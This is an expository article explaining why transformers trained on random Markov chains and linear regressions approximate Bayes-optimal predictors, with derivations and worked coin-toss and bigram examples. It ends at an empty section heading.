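# Transformers as Bayes-optimal in-context predictors for Markov chains and linear regression

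## What do "in-context learning" and "Bayes-optimal" mean here?

In in-context learning, a trained model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a large language model can complete with "dog" after seeing only two translated words.

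One explanation of this ability is that a model trained on sequences from many different tasks predicts roughly as a Bayesian statistician would who knew how common each task was and used the prompt to update the probability of each one. Nobody can write down what that statistician would predict for ordinary language, but the ideal prediction has an exact formula for two simpler families of tasks: random Markov chains, where each symbol depends only on the one before it, and random linear regressions, where an output is a weighted sum of some inputs, usually with noise. Researchers can therefore compare a trained transformer's output with the ideal prediction on these tasks.

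### Transformers and prompts

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and returns a probability for each possible next token $x_{t+1}$. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and states of the chain in the Markov chain experiments. For regression, the network takes numbers as input and usually returns a single number.

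Inside the network every position in the sequence has a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. The attention layers carry information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the architecture, defines the output of attention as a weighted sum. At each position $i$ the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

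$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, so the output $z_i$ is a weighted average of the values at position $i$ and earlier. Later positions are excluded, since otherwise the network could copy the very token it has to predict during training. Most transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately.

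Averages of this kind are closely related to counts. If the tokens are coin tosses and the value vectors hold a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails, then equal attention weights make the output the proportion of heads so far, and weights spread equally over only certain positions make it the proportion of heads among those positions.

Training adjusts the matrices, which then stay fixed. The attention weights still vary with the prompt because they depend on the queries and keys computed from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) says that the parameters store a general procedure, while the activations (the vectors computed along the way) store what is specific to the current prompt.

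The term "in-context learning" became common with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples into its prompt and did not update its weights. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. Garg and colleagues gave the term a narrower, measurable meaning. They fix a distribution over functions and a distribution over inputs, and draw one function $f$ for each prompt. The prompt lists several random inputs, each followed by its value under $f$, and ends with a new input $x_{\text{query}}$ whose value is missing. The model learns in context, in this sense, if its average error in predicting $f(x_{\text{query}})$ stays below a given bound. Whether it does can depend on the two distributions. Prompts from a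 Markov chain have no separate inputs and outputs, but each step from one state to the next serves as an example.

### Drawing a task, then a sequence

The synthetic experiments generate each training sequence by drawing a new task, $\theta$, from a probability distribution over tasks, then drawing a sequence from the process that $\theta$ specifies. The transformer receives only the tokens, not $\theta$, so it must get any information about the current task from earlier tokens in the same sequence. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, call a transformer trained on such data a "Bayes-filtered transformer".

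In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024), the task is the transition matrix of a Markov chain, usually with two or three states. Row $i$ of the matrix lists the probabilities of each next state when the current state is $i$. For Garg and colleagues, the task is a vector $w$ of 20 weights, and the prompt contains random inputs $x_i$ with the outputs $w \cdot x_i$. Both groups average the training loss over every position in the sequence, so the same model has to handle both short and long prompts.

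Four terms from Bayesian statistics describe the prediction problem this sets up. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ is the distribution over tasks before any of the prompt is seen. The *likelihood* $p(x_{1:t} \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the observed prompt if the task is $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over tasks once the prompt is taken into account:

$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{p(x_{1:t} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(x_{1:t})} .$$

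The *posterior predictive* is the distribution of the next observation, averaged over the posterior:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid \theta, x_{1:t})\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:t})\, d\theta .$$

The Bayes-optimal prediction averages the forecasts for each possible task, weighted by the task's posterior probability. This average is an integral over tasks, or a sum if the prior covers only finitely many.

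For a Markov chain, each row of the transition matrix is a list of probabilities that sum to one, so its prior has to be a distribution over such lists. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density at $(p_1, \dots, p_k)$ is proportional to $\prod_j p_j^{\alpha_j - 1}$ for positive constants $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$. When every $\alpha_j$ equals 1, all probability vectors are equally likely, and this is the case that Edelman and colleagues mainly study. Larger constants concentrate the draws around the average vector, whose entries are $\alpha_j / \sum_i \alpha_i$. Constants below 1 favour vectors that put most of the probability on one outcome. With only two outcomes, the Dirichlet is called the Beta distribution.

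Regression weights can be any real numbers, and the standard prior for them is a Gaussian, $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I)$. Each weight is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, so very large weights are improbable before any data arrive. The exact formulas exist because a Dirichlet prior combined with counts of outcomes gives another Dirichlet, and a Gaussian prior combined with linear data and Gaussian noise gives another Gaussian.

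### A coin of unknown bias

A coin toss is the simplest case, and it involves most of the reasoning. The coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, and the prior for $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, also written Beta(1, 1). In an example from Aswadi and colleagues, the prompt is a record of 32 tosses with 5 heads and 27 tails.

Any particular sequence with those counts has likelihood $\theta^5 (1-\theta)^{27}$. The prior density is constant, so the posterior density is proportional to the same expression. A Beta($a$, $b$) density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, which makes the posterior Beta(6, 28). The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of $\theta$ over this posterior, and the mean of a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution is $a/(a+b)$:

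$$p(\text{heads} \mid \text{5 heads in 32}) = \frac{6}{34} \approx 0.176 .$$

The raw frequency is $5/32 \approx 0.156$. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, which pulls the estimate a little towards one half.

The posterior's standard deviation is about 0.064, so a fair range of biases is still plausible, and that matters for forecasts further ahead. The probability that the next two tosses both come up heads is $\frac{6}{34} \times \frac{7}{35} \approx 0.035$, where the second factor is larger because a sixth head would be evidence for a higher $\theta$. Squaring 0.176, which treats the bias as known, gives only 0.031. The order of the 32 tosses does not affect any of these figures. Statisticians call a sequence *exchangeable* when its probability does not depend on the order of its observations.

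To say that one forecast is better than another takes a loss. *Log loss* is $-\ln q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that then occurred. The forecast of 0.176 for heads costs 1.73 if heads comes up and 0.19 if tails does. When outcomes follow a distribution $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected extra log loss from using $q$ in place of $p$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

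$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With the posterior predictive as $p$ and the raw frequency as $q$, it is only about 0.0015 after these 32 tosses. After a single toss that landed tails, it is infinite, because the raw frequency gives heads a probability of zero while the posterior predictive gives it one third. Two predictors can therefore be nearly indistinguishable on a long prompt and far apart on a short one, which is a good reason to compare them at every length.

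*Squared loss*, $(\hat{y} - y)^2$, is the usual choice when the outcome $y$ is a number. The prediction $\hat{y}$ that minimises its expected value is the mean of the posterior predictive. With heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, this mean is again 6/34. The choice of loss matters more in regression, because the mean does not determine the rest of the distribution. Aswadi and colleagues point out that training on squared loss fits only the mean of the posterior predictive, so the transformer's output does not indicate how uncertain the prediction should be.

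### Optimal with respect to what?

The *Bayes-optimal predictor* is the predictor with the lowest expected loss under a stated prior, likelihood and loss function. The expectation is over both the draw of the task and the draw of the sequence. The term has no definite meaning unless the prior, likelihood and loss are all specified, and the same 32 tosses can show how much the optimal prediction depends on each.

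The Bayes-optimal forecast depends on the prior. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works through a case with only two possible coins, equally likely at the start, one landing heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the odds in favour of the second coin are $4^{22}$ to 1, or about 18 trillion to 1, and the optimal forecast for heads is 0.2 to many decimal places. Under the uniform prior, the optimal forecast was 0.176.

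The likelihood can matter much more. Suppose the record is 27 tails followed by 5 heads. If tosses are independent given the bias, their order is irrelevant and the probability that the next toss is heads is still 6/34. Now suppose each toss can depend on the one before, as in a two-state Markov chain, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads after each state. The last toss was heads, so only the tosses that followed earlier heads are relevant. All four of those were heads, so the same arithmetic gives $(4+1)/(4+2) = 5/6$.

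If the loss is the absolute error $|\hat{y} - y|$ instead of the squared error, the best single number to predict for the next toss is 0, because tails is more probable than heads.

Bayes-optimal also means optimal on average over tasks, so a transformer that comes close to the Bayes-optimal predictor can still do worse than another method on a particular task. For example, if a coin's true bias were exactly 5/32, the raw frequency would beat the Bayes-optimal forecast at this point. Someone who already knew the bias of every coin would do better on average than either. Even when the transformer's gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor is small, its forecasts may still often be wrong, because coin flips are unpredictable even when the bias is known, and no predictor can remove that part of the loss.

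### Where the idea came from

A 2023 survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, credits the Bayesian reading of in-context learning to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They modelled each training document as generated by a hidden "concept" drawn from a prior, and argued that a model that can infer a document's concept can also infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt. Their theory assumed that the language model had fitted its training distribution exactly. Researchers have used small synthetic tasks to test how close real transformers come to this ideal. Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on simple classes of function. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, compared such models with the Bayesian prediction at every prompt length, and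 Edelman and colleagues introduced the version with random Markov chains. In all of these studies the experimenters choose the prior, so for the simpler tasks they can calculate the optimal prediction and measure how far the transformer's prediction is from it.

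## Why would training on next-token prediction produce a Bayesian predictor?

The training procedure in these experiments has no explicit Bayesian step. Gradient descent simply adjusts the weights, step by step, to lower the log loss. The reason to expect a Bayesian predictor is a short argument about the lowest loss that any network could reach:

1. Each training sequence has its own task, a fresh draw from the prior.
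2. In such data, the probability of the next token given the earlier ones is the posterior predictive.
3. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals that probability.
4. Training brings the network to the lowest expected loss.

If all four statements hold, the trained network outputs the posterior predictive. Those about the next-token probability and log loss are mathematical facts, but the other two, about fresh tasks and successful training, are assumptions, and either can fail in practice.

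*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an early general version of the argument, written mainly with recurrent networks in mind, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to transformers.

### Bayes' rule in the training data

Suppose the training data consist of 1.2 million sequences of three coin tosses, each from a new coin whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1. About 400,000 sequences begin with two heads, and about 300,000 of those continue with a third. That proportion, 3/4, is also the posterior predictive probability of heads after two heads. Coins that favour heads are overrepresented among the sequences that begin with two heads, so selecting those sequences reweights the coins exactly as Bayes' rule would.

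The same holds for any prior and likelihood, by the definition of conditional probability:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\int p(x_{1:t+1} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int p(x_{1:t} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta} .$$

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the posterior predictive. Ortega and colleagues call such samples "Bayes-filtered", hence the term "Bayes-filtered transformer". The result depends on the task staying hidden, so the network must start every sequence from the same state.

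### The loss decomposition

Let $p$ be the distribution of the training sequences and $q$ the network's forecasts. After a particular prefix $x_{1:t}$, the next token follows $p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})$, so the expected log loss is $-\sum_x p(x \mid x_{1:t}) \ln q(x \mid x_{1:t})$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x p(x \mid x_{1:t}) \ln p(x \mid x_{1:t})$ splits it into an entropy and a KL divergence:

$$-\sum_x p(x \mid x_{1:t}) \ln p(x \mid x_{1:t}) \;+\; \sum_x p(x \mid x_{1:t}) \ln \frac{p(x \mid x_{1:t})}{q(x \mid x_{1:t})} .$$

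Averaging over the prefixes that occur in training gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})\big] = H(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\big)\Big] .$$

The entropy $H$ is the average loss of a forecaster who always gives the true conditional probabilities. It does not depend on the network, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence. The divergence is zero only if the network's forecast equals the posterior predictive after every prefix with positive probability.

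For example, if a coin's bias is drawn from a uniform prior, then after one toss the posterior predictive gives probability 2/3 to the same side coming up again, and its expected loss on the second toss is 0.6365. A network that ignored the first toss and always answered 1/2 would have an expected loss of 0.6931, and the extra 0.0566 is the KL divergence between the two predictions. A predictor that knew each coin's bias would have an expected loss of 0.5, so 0.1365 of the 0.6365 entropy comes from not knowing the bias. No network can avoid that part at this position, though it shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

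The training loss is the sum of this expression over all positions. The posterior predictive minimises every term of the sum, so at the optimum the network does not have to sacrifice accuracy on short prompts to gain it on long ones. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) expresses the sum as a single KL divergence between two distributions over complete sequences.

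Müller and colleagues derived the identity for prompts that contain a set of labelled examples and a new input. For most priors nobody can calculate the posterior predictive exactly, but sampling datasets from the prior is often easy, so they trained transformers on such samples to predict held-out labels. In one test the prior was over Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, with randomly drawn settings for features such as smoothness. The posterior predictive has no exact formula in that case, but the decomposition implies that whichever of two predictors has the lower expected loss is closer on average to the optimum. The transformer had a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

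### Squared loss

In regression, let $m$ be the mean of the posterior predictive for the query's output $y$. For any prediction $\hat{y}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y} - y)^2 \mid \text{prompt}\big] = (\hat{y} - m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid \text{prompt}) ,$$

because the cross term contains the average of $m - y$, which is zero. The best prediction is therefore $\hat{y} = m$. If $y = w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ plus noise with mean zero, then $m = \mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{prompt}] \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, so the optimal predictor simply uses the posterior mean of the weights.

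The variance comes from the noise in $y$ and the remaining uncertainty about $w$. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) call the second part the posterior variance, and the average of $(\hat{y} - m)^2$ the Bayes gap. Better training can reduce only the Bayes gap. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the network, and it falls on average as the prompt includes more examples.

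As Aswadi and colleagues note, training on squared loss is equivalent to training on log loss with a network that outputs a Gaussian of fixed variance. Neither decomposition uses any property of transformers, so the architecture matters only for whether a network can reach the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates the squared-loss version for an arbitrary in-context predictor.

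### What has to be true of the network and its training

The model needs enough capacity, enough data and successful optimisation to reach the optimum. That optimum is the Bayesian predictor for the stated prior only if the training tasks are fresh draws from that prior.

**Capacity.** The network must be able to represent the posterior predictive, or something very close to it. If it cannot, the best it can do is the forecast with the smallest average divergence among those it can represent. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly, a single attention layer without the exponential weighting. Given $n$ examples, it predicts

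$$\hat{y} = x_{\text{query}} \cdot \Gamma \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i \Big) ,$$

where training chooses the matrix $\Gamma$. When the inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights have prior variance $\tau^2$, the best choice multiplies every coordinate by

$$\frac{n}{n + 1 + d + \sigma^2/\tau^2} .$$

With $d = 20$ and $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$, that factor is about 0.48 for prompts of 20 examples and 0.90 for prompts of 200. The trained layer has only one $\Gamma$, so it cannot match both values. Wu and colleagues prove that the layer's error can come close to that of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), the Bayes-optimal method, when test prompts are about as long as the training prompts. Its error may be higher than ridge regression's when the lengths are very different.

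The decomposition applies to the expected loss, but training minimises the loss on a sample. A network trained repeatedly on the same sequences can lower its loss by memorising which token followed each prefix. If a prefix occurs only once in the sample, the forecast that minimises the training loss gives probability one to the token that followed it. The synthetic experiments mostly avoid this by generating new sequences at every step. Müller and colleagues point out that overfitting is then impossible and that any real improvement in the training loss brings the network closer to the posterior predictive. The number of sequences still matters. For the one-layer model, Wu and colleagues' bound on the excess error after $T$ training tasks is at worst of order $d^2/T$, up to logarithmic factors, and can be much smaller when most of the variation in the inputs lies in a few directions.

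A transformer can fall short of the Bayes-optimal predictor because it has seen too little data or because it is too small, and training it on more data can help show which. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on a difficult family of Markov chains with 16 tokens. Each token stands for a pair of hidden coordinates, each coordinate follows its own chain, and the table that links tokens to pairs changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, a two-layer transformer trained on 6.4 million sequences had an expected loss 0.105 bits per token above the optimum. Training on four times as many sequences reduced this gap only to 0.091 bits. For an eight-layer transformer, the gap fell from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits when the number of sequences doubled from 12.8 to 25.6 million. Two layers seem to have been too few for the task, while the eight-layer model was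 still improving with more data.

A gap of this size also limits how far the forecasts can be from optimal. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average KL divergence is $\varepsilon$ (in natural-log units), the probabilities that the network and the optimal predictor give to any set of next tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ on average. For 0.0024 bits, that is about three percentage points. So even a network that only comes close to the minimum loss makes forecasts close to the posterior predictive on most prompts it would meet in training.

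Gradient descent may fail to find the optimal predictor even if the network can represent it. Ortega and colleagues assumed that training finds the minimum, and called this "a very strong assumption". Wu and colleagues treat $\Gamma$ as a single matrix, which makes the loss convex, so it has no bad local minima. The loss is not convex in the usual parameterisation of attention, and they left that case open.

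The evidence that training succeeds is mostly experimental. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on prediction problems and on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved much like the Bayes-optimal ones. The paper also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of training, meaning that a network that reached one would stay there, but that alone does not show that training from a random start would reach one.

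Genewein and colleagues expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they get better. This is true by definition if "better" means a lower expected loss on the training distribution, but it does not follow if "better" means higher scores on other tasks.

The argument assumes that training tasks are drawn fresh from the stated prior. The minimiser is the posterior predictive for the distribution that actually produced the training data, which may not be the one the experimenters intended. If they draw a finite set of tasks once and reuse it, the prior covers only those tasks. If the mix of tasks changes during training, there may be no single prior for the network to fit, and Feder and Urbanke expect the match with a Bayesian predictor to fail when the data are not fresh draws from a stable class.

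They also measured how much the prior affects predictions of coin flips. They trained one transformer on coins that landed heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each equally often, and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. On the same test sequences from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which agrees to well within the sampling error of 0.015 bits. Because both transformers were given identical prompts, the difference in their forecasts came from their weights. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, regard storing the prior in the weights as a limitation, because a user with a different prior would have to retrain the network. They instead train on many priors and begin each prompt with example datasets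 from which the network can infer the relevant one.

### Limits of the argument

Even when every assumption holds, the conclusion covers only prompts that training can produce. The decomposition weights each prefix by its probability, so the network's output on a prefix with probability zero doesn't affect the loss. Müller and colleagues include this restriction in their proof. Suppose every training coin has either two heads or two tails. A prompt with one head and one tail never occurs, so a network could make any forecast for it and still have the minimum loss. Bayes' rule doesn't define a forecast for this prompt either, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

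Very rare prompts raise nearly the same problem. If all training coins have biases between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of 32 heads in a row is at most $0.6^{32}$, or about 8 in 100 million. Ten million training sequences would probably contain no such run. The posterior predictive for heads after such a run is well defined and cannot exceed 0.6, but training would have almost no influence on the network's prediction. Ortega and colleagues note that accuracy on inputs absent from training depends on how well the network generalises, and they specifically mention sequences longer than those in training.

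Genewein and colleagues trained a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then looked for a prefix that would make it predict well for a coin with bias 0.2. Even the best sequence of six real tosses left it short of optimal performance, as expected, because six tosses leave a Bayesian unsure of the bias. But six input vectors that corresponded to no token brought it to optimal performance. Such vectors have no likelihood under any task, so Bayes' rule doesn't predict their effect.

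The argument also does not determine how the network computes its predictions. For a coin with a uniform prior over its bias, the optimal forecast after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which a network can calculate from two counts without representing a distribution over biases. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and found that its memory states, projected onto two dimensions, formed a grid much like a table of head and tail counts. They added that the loss does not force the memory to be this compact, and that runs from different random starting weights can produce different internal states. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching a Bayesian predictor's loss does not establish that a transformer computes a posterior.

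### From a predictor to a prior

Next-token forecasts can determine a prior over tasks, even though they are defined without reference to tasks. Multiplying the forecasts together gives the probability of any finite sequence, $q(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$. Aswadi and colleagues explain that, by the Ionescu–Tulcea theorem, the forecasts determine a unique distribution over infinite sequences. The question is then whether some prior over tasks would generate the same distribution.

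For coin tosses, de Finetti's theorem supplies the answer. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, so that reordering any finite number of its tosses leaves their probability unchanged, then there is exactly one prior $\mu$ over biases for which

$$q(x_{1:n}) = \int_0^1 \theta^{h} (1-\theta)^{n-h} \, d\mu(\theta)$$

for every sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. Under this distribution the proportion of heads settles down to a limit, which varies from one infinite sequence to another, and $\mu$ is the distribution of that limit. This is why Aswadi and colleagues can estimate a model's implied prior by sampling long sequences from it.

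The forecast $(h+1)/(n+2)$ passes the test. It gives heads–heads–tails a probability of $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac14 = \frac{1}{12}$ and heads–tails–heads a probability of $\frac12 \cdot \frac13 \cdot \frac24 = \frac{1}{12}$. In general, a particular sequence of $n$ flips with $h$ heads has probability $h!\,(n-h)!/(n+1)!$, so every number of heads from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. Only the uniform prior has this property for every $n$, so the forecasting rule alone determines the prior.

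Suppose a forecaster always gives probability 2/3 to the last outcome repeating, and the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. Then heads–heads–tails has probability 1/9 and heads–tails–heads has probability 1/18. No prior over the bias of a coin can produce both, because it would give the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heads and tails. These forecasts do correspond to a Markov chain, and Markov chains satisfy a weaker symmetry. A process is *Markov exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence depends only on its first state and on how many times each transition occurs. For example, AABAB and ABAAB both start at A and contain one move from A to A, two from A to B and one from B to A. Every transition matrix therefore gives them the same probability, given that they start at A.

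Diaconis and Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for Markov exchangeable processes. If such a process returns to every state infinitely often, it is equivalent to drawing a transition matrix from a prior and then running the chain with that matrix. The row for state A consists of the long-run frequencies of the moves out of A, which exist only if the process keeps returning to A. For linear regression, de Finetti's theorem applies to the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the least-squares fit to an infinite sequence of pairs recovers the weights.

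A network that matched the posterior predictive after every possible prefix would satisfy these conditions, and its implied prior would be the training prior. A trained network only approximates those forecasts, so Aswadi and colleagues stress that the conditions need to be established for it separately. It is not enough to make the output independent of the order of the examples, as Müller and colleagues did by removing position information from their transformer. For example, a forecaster could give probability 0.9 to whichever side of a coin has come up more often so far, and 0.5 when the counts are equal. These forecasts depend only on the counts, but they give heads–heads–tails probability 0.045 and heads–tails–heads 0.025. Any prior over the coin's bias would give the two sequences equal probability, so none could have produced these forecasts.

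## What are the optimal predictors for a random Markov chain and a random linear regression?

The optimal predictor comes from the posterior predictive, which has a short formula under some priors. If the rows of the Markov chain's transition matrix come from Dirichlet distributions, the optimal predictor counts how often each state followed the current one earlier in the prompt and adds a small constant to each count. If the regression weights come from a Gaussian, it is the ridge predictor, whose penalty on large weights depends on the noise and the prior.

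### Random Markov chains

Let $P$ be the transition matrix of a $k$-state chain, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. Each row of $P$ is drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of moves from $i$ to $j$ in the prompt $x_1, \dots, x_t$, and let $N_i = \sum_j c_{ij}$ be the number of moves out of $i$.

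Every move from $i$ to $j$ multiplies the probability of the prompt by $P_{ij}$, whenever it happens. The likelihood is therefore

$$p(x_{1:t} \mid P) = p(x_1 \mid P) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \prod_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}} .$$

As *Efficient Bayesian estimation of Markov model transition matrices with given stationary distribution* (2013) points out, the transition counts and the probability of the first state determine this expression completely. Suppose for now that the first state has nothing to do with $P$. In the experiments of Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, for example, every state is equally likely to come first. Then $p(x_1)$ is a constant and cancels in Bayes' rule. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior density adds the exponents:

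$$p(P \mid x_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} \prod_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}^{\,c_{ij} + \alpha_j - 1} .$$

This is again a product of Dirichlet densities, one for each row, with $c_{ij} + \alpha_j$ in place of $\alpha_j$. The prior is therefore *conjugate*, meaning that the posterior has the same form.

If the current state is $i$, the probability that the next state is $j$ is the posterior mean of $P_{ij}$. To find it, take a Dirichlet distribution with constants $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and total $A$. The integral of $\prod_j p_j^{a_j - 1}$ over all probability vectors is $\prod_j \Gamma(a_j) / \Gamma(A)$, where $\Gamma$ is the extension of the factorial that satisfies $\Gamma(a+1) = a\,\Gamma(a)$. The mean of $p_j$ is the same integral with $a_j$ raised by one, divided by the original integral:

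$$\mathbb{E}[p_j] = \frac{\Gamma(a_j + 1)}{\Gamma(a_j)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(A+1)} = \frac{a_j}{A} .$$

Substituting the posterior's constants gives the optimal forecast:

$$p(x_{t+1} = j \mid x_{1:t},\, x_t = i) = \frac{c_{ij} + \alpha_j}{N_i + \sum_{m} \alpha_m} .$$

This is the *bigram predictor*, so called because it counts pairs of adjacent tokens. The constants act as imaginary transitions that the predictor counts before the chain starts.

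The formula uses only moves out of the current state because the rows are independent under the prior. What the chain does after state 1 is no evidence about what it does after state 2. If the constants were unknown, moves out of other states would also be evidence, because every row would carry information about the constants.

Each chain's next state depends only on its current state, but the optimal predictor needs the whole prompt, because any earlier visit to the current state, however long ago, is evidence about that state's row of the transition matrix. *MAP segmentation in Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2020) notes that when the transition matrix is random, the states no longer form a Markov chain and have a longer memory.

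*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes an urn scheme that produces the same sequences without a transition matrix. Each state has its own urn, which starts with a quantity $\alpha_j$ of each colour $j$. At every step, we draw a ball from the current state's urn, return it with one more of the same colour, and move to the state of that colour. The survey also reports a converse by the statistician Sandy Zabell for processes that are Markov exchangeable and keep returning to their states. Roughly, if the forecast for a move from $i$ to $j$ depends only on $c_{ij}$ and $N_i$, the rule must be the smoothed count above and the prior must consist of independent Dirichlet rows.

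*Inferring Markov Chains* (Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler) derives the formula for chains of any order $m$, where the next token depends on the last $m$ tokens. The only change is that each string of $m$ tokens gets its own row. A second-order chain with three states has nine rows and 27 counts, so each row gets less data from the same prompt.

### A six-token example

For example, the prompt 1 2 2 3 1 2, from a chain with three states, contains five transitions: 1→2 twice, and 2→2, 2→3 and 3→1 once each. The current state is 2, and the two earlier transitions from 2 went once to 2 and once to 3.

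Under the uniform prior every $\alpha_j$ is 1, and the forecast for states 1, 2 and 3 is

$$\left( \frac{0+1}{2+3},\; \frac{1+1}{2+3},\; \frac{1+1}{2+3} \right) = (0.2,\; 0.4,\; 0.4) .$$

Other predictors give different answers for the same prompt:

| Predictor | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram, every $\alpha_j = 1$ (uniform prior) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bigram, every $\alpha_j = 0.5$ | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
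| Bigram, every $\alpha_j = 0.1$ | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Raw bigram frequencies | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed unigram counts | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The constant 0.5 corresponds to the Jeffreys prior, a common default that *Predictive Bayesian selection of multistep Markov chains* (2017) mentions as an alternative to the uniform prior. With a constant as small as 0.1, the prior favours very lopsided rows. After a single move out of a state, the next move out of it goes to the same place with probability $(1 + \alpha)/(1 + 3\alpha)$, which is one half under the uniform prior and about 85% when $\alpha = 0.1$. Under such a lopsided prior, it is therefore reasonable to give an unseen move only 4%.

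The unigram predictor ignores order. State 1 occurs twice in the prompt, state 2 three times and state 3 once, so adding one to each count and normalizing gives $(3/9, 4/9, 2/9)$. This forecast would be optimal if the tokens were independent draws from one unknown distribution with a uniform prior. For a Markov chain, it only approximates the best forecast that ignores order. Edelman and colleagues explain that computing the best one would require a posterior over the chain's long-run state frequencies, which have no simple distribution when the transition matrix is random, so they use the unigram counts instead.

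If the uniform prior is the true one, the expected extra log loss on the next token is 0.09 for the unigram counts and 0.16 for the bigram predictor with $\alpha = 0.1$. On this short prompt, using the right statistic with the wrong prior therefore gives a higher loss than ignoring order. The ranking usually reverses on longer prompts, because the bigram predictor's error shrinks as the counts grow, while the unigram forecast converges to the long-run frequencies, which generally differ from the transition probabilities from the current state. The raw bigram frequencies have an infinite expected loss on the short prompt because they assign zero probability to a move to state 1, which has probability 0.2.

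The sequence 1 2 3 1 2 2 contains the same five moves, so by Markov exchangeability it has the same probability, which is 1/216 under the uniform prior, given the first state. It also ends in state 2, so the forecast is again (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

### When the first state depends on the chain

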